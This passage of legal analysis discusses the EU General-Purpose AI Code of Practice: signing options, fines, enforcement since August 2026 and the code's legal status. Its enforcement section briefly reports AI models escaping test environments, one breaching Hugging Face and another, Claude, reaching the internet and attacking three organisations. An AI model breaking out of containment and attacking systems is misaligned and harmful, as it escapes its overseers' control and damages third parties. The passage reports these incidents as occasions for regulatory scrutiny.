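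The threat of common rules was also weaker than it looks. The Commission was free not to act, and it would have needed time to draft the rules and get them through the committee. Common rules would have applied to the whole industry, while any single company could stay out and leave its competitors to finish the code. Meta, for example, said in February 2025 that it would not sign the draft as it stood then. Either the prospect of common rules did not deter it, or it expected its objections to change the text.

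The threat of common rules probably gave providers some reason to take part in the drafting, as did the chance to shape the text. It explains much less about why companies signed, because a refusal to sign does not make a code unfinished or inadequate and so could not by itself lead to common rules.

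## Signing a code or proving compliance another way

While no harmonised standard exists, a provider of a general-purpose model can show that it meets its duties by signing the whole code, signing some of its chapters, or signing nothing and demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance". The choice depends on Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which the Omnibus did not amend, and on how the Commission treats providers that choose each option in practice.

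### What following the code proves

Following the code is evidence of compliance, but it is not conclusive and does not create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. If a signatory ran every evaluation in the safety chapter but missed a serious risk that a competent developer would have found, the Commission could still conclude that the signatory had breached Article 55.

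A signatory that breaks a commitment in the code does not automatically breach the Act. The European Commission says the code "does not impose obligations", so a signatory that skips a measure may still meet the underlying duty another way, though it would have to show how.

Most of the practical benefits of signing a code come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For providers that adhere to an adequate code, the Commission promises to focus enforcement on monitoring whether they keep to it. It also promises them "increased trust" and may reduce a fine based on measures they have carried out.

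The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but they restrict the Commission to some extent. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own published rules of conduct in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A signatory could therefore object if the Commission completely ignored its adherence to the code. It could not object simply to being investigated, because the Commission's promise concerns only the focus of enforcement.

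These guidelines remain current. The official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), had the original text in May 2026, and no newer version was known in early December. One paragraph is out of date because it still describes the power to approve a code by implementing act.

### Signing the whole code

To sign, a senior executive or someone else who can bind the company fills in a form and emails it to the AI Office. The European Commission has set no deadline, and a company that only plans to develop a model may sign too. Signatories can withdraw at any time. If the AI Office updates the code, it will invite them to sign the new text.

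Only the transparency and copyright chapters are relevant to providers whose models present no systemic risk. These providers may add the safety chapter, but must then specify which of their models it will cover.

Signatories also have a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by their supervisor, the AI Office, where they and the Office can work out how to apply the code consistently. During the first year, the Office also undertook to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every measure as acting in good faith, but this leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

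The main risk in signing is that it gives the Commission a detailed list of measures to check. A company that has accepted a measure as a suitable way to comply will find it harder to argue later that the measure was unnecessary.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories. By September the Commission listed only 21, and that list was still the newest available in early December.

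Eight names had disappeared from the list of signatories and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission gave no reason. None of the eight, which include Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, is a well-known model developer, so the change is weak evidence about support for the code among the companies that matter most to it. All the large American signatories remained. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on either list.

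### Signing some chapters

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore has to demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Under the guidelines, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the code "in that respect" but keeps them for the chapters it has signed.

It is less clear that the Act allows this. Under Article 56(7), providers whose models present no systemic risk may limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties, unless they declare an interest in joining "the full code". xAI did the reverse, limiting its adherence to the duties on systemic risk. One could infer that providers of models with systemic risk must sign the whole code or none of it, since the Act makes an exception only for providers of models without such risk.

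Whether a provider can sign only some of the three chapters depends partly on whether they are separate codes or parts of one. A provider can choose among separate codes, but if the chapters form a single code, signing only one might not count as adhering to it at all. The Commission published the chapters as three separately authored documents, but each refers to "this Code of Practice", and the signature form also treats them as one code.

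Articles 53(4) and 55(2) offer a way around the problem, because each lets a provider rely on a code for a separate set of duties. A company can therefore use the code for Article 55 and prove compliance with Article 53 another way. This fits xAI's choice well. It supports signing the copyright chapter without the transparency chapter less well, because both concern duties in Article 53(1). Even so, banning that would serve little purpose, since the provider must still meet the duties covered by the chapter it left out.

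The Commission's practice is therefore defensible. A court may never have to rule on it, because providers benefit from the flexibility and so have no reason to challenge it.

### Signing nothing

A provider that does not sign a code must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission". The Act provides no procedure for confirming in advance that a provider's approach is adequate.

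In its guidelines, the Commission expects such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the code. The AI Office may also take technical standards into account. For example, a company that protects its model weights under an established security standard could show which of the code's security measures the standard matches and justify the remaining differences.

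Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include source code, model weights and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests.

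Meta is the best-known company to choose this route. It argued that the code held back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Legal uncertainty is an odd reason not to sign, because a non-signatory has less certainty about what the Commission will accept. The complaint about scope is more serious. If a measure in the code does exceed the Act, a signatory has promised to do more than the law requires, while a company that hasn't signed can meet its statutory duty without that measure. Meta doesn't reject codes of practice in general, since the Commission named it in July 2026 among the signatories of the separate code on AI-generated content.

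### How large a fine could be

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. It can also fine one that fails to answer a formal request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

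| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. These are maximums, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

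Signing a code doesn't lower the maximum fine, but it can affect the size of the fine imposed. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments "made" in codes of practice. Under the guidelines, however, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the provider has implemented them. The article prevails over the guidelines, so the Commission must consider the commitments. But it does not have to reduce the fine, and neither text sets a percentage for a reduction.

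If the company with €20 billion in turnover had protected its model weights poorly, it could point to the security measures it had put in place under the code. Its copyright commitments would presumably help it very little. A commitment it had made and ignored could even count against it, as evidence that it knew what was needed and was at least negligent.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. The Commission had held such talks with providers during the first year and expected to continue or intensify them after 2 August 2026.

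Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests followed on 24 August. He says the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether the rules apply to them, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

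Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published their training summary or had not answered informal requests.

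The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, as reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The September list of signatories had 22 companies, including xAI, so at least nine recipients were not on it. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. This suggests cooperation matters as much as a signature, although signing probably makes close contact more likely. No public account mentions separate questions for non-signatories.

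The most serious cases so far concern two signatories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

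Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines under these rules.

The companies could argue that the Act doesn't apply, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but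 legal experts have doubted this. If the Act doesn't apply, the Commission can't fine the companies for breaking the code alone, because the code is voluntary.

If the Commission opens proceedings, it must send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response before imposing a fine. In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation allows it to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement.

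Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can also trigger an investigation. Since 31 July 2026, they have been able to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), whether or not the model's provider has signed the code.

Enforcement will depend on whether the Commission can check what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example by checking evaluation results. Verification matters for all providers, but especially for signatories, because the Commission has promised them "increased trust".

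### Is the code voluntary only in name?

Some companies may feel that they have no real choice but to sign. A non-signatory faces more questions and has to explain its measures, preferably by comparing them with the code it rejected. The code is also the only detailed description of compliance that the Commission has accepted, since no harmonised standard is available. Mätzler's phrase about complying with the "three chapters another way" shows how easily practitioners treat the code as the rule, although companies have to comply with the Act's duties rather than the chapters.

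However, most of the burden comes from the Act. Even without a code, Meta would have to document its models, manage systemic risks and prove that it did both. A supervisor can also reasonably ask more questions of a company whose methods it doesn't know. The Act has no penalty for refusing to sign, and enforcement since August doesn't suggest an informal one. The two companies closest to formal proceedings have signed, while no proceedings against Meta have become public.

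The objection is stronger for small providers. Meta can afford lawyers and engineers to design and defend its own approach, but a start-up may find it much cheaper to adopt the code, so its legal right to choose another approach may be of little practical use.

For now, the code is voluntary in law, but the Commission is likely to use it as the benchmark for every provider. Whether it is voluntary in practice depends on how the Commission treats a measure that differs from the code but protects people equally well. If the Commission accepted only close copies, the code would in effect be compulsory, and a provider could challenge a resulting fine on the ground that Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow other means of showing compliance. No public decision has tested this yet.

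### Is the code part of EU law?

The co-chair of the drafting work on copyright argues that the code became part of EU law through the adequacy assessment. The closest precedent is *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building materials in Ireland. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law and that the Court can interpret it, even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied on the Commission's control over the process and on the standard's legal effects once its reference appears in the Official Journal.

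The code resembles a harmonised standard in some of these respects. The AI Office organised the drafting, the Commission assessed the result, and the Act attaches a consequence to following it. But that consequence is much weaker than the one for following a harmonised standard, as recital 41 of the Omnibus confirms. The claim is plausible, but *James Elliott* does not establish it.

A court could probably interpret the code without settling this point. If a signatory challenged a Commission fine, the EU courts would have to decide what the company had committed to, at least to review the size of the fine. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. A national court hearing a dispute between a publisher and an AI company could also ask the Court of Justice about the copyright chapter. The Court would first have to decide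 whether it has jurisdiction to interpret a text that independent experts wrote.

Challenging the adequacy assessment itself would be harder. The Commission issued it as an opinion, and Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows courts to annul only acts with binding legal effects. A challenger could argue that the assessment has such effects because it determines whether providers can rely on the code, but the normal two-month time limit for challenging the 2025 assessment has long passed.

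An indirect challenge is more promising. In *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), the Court held that nobody could seek annulment of the EU banking authority's non-binding guidelines, but that it could examine their validity if a national court asked it to. The same reasoning could apply to an adequacy assessment.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8 of the code, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the commitment. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a provision so that it has practical effect).

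The report does not prove that the code is law. Lawyers also consider wording, context and purpose when they interpret contracts, and a report cannot change a code's legal status. The use of *effet utile* is stronger evidence, because EU courts developed that principle to interpret EU law.

The report is useful to signatories mainly as a guide to what they may have to show. Under Measure 8.1, a company must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report adds a detailed checklist for this measure. A signatory that names four people but doesn't give them the staff, money, information and computing power that Measure 8.2 calls for would struggle to persuade the AI Office that it had kept its commitment.
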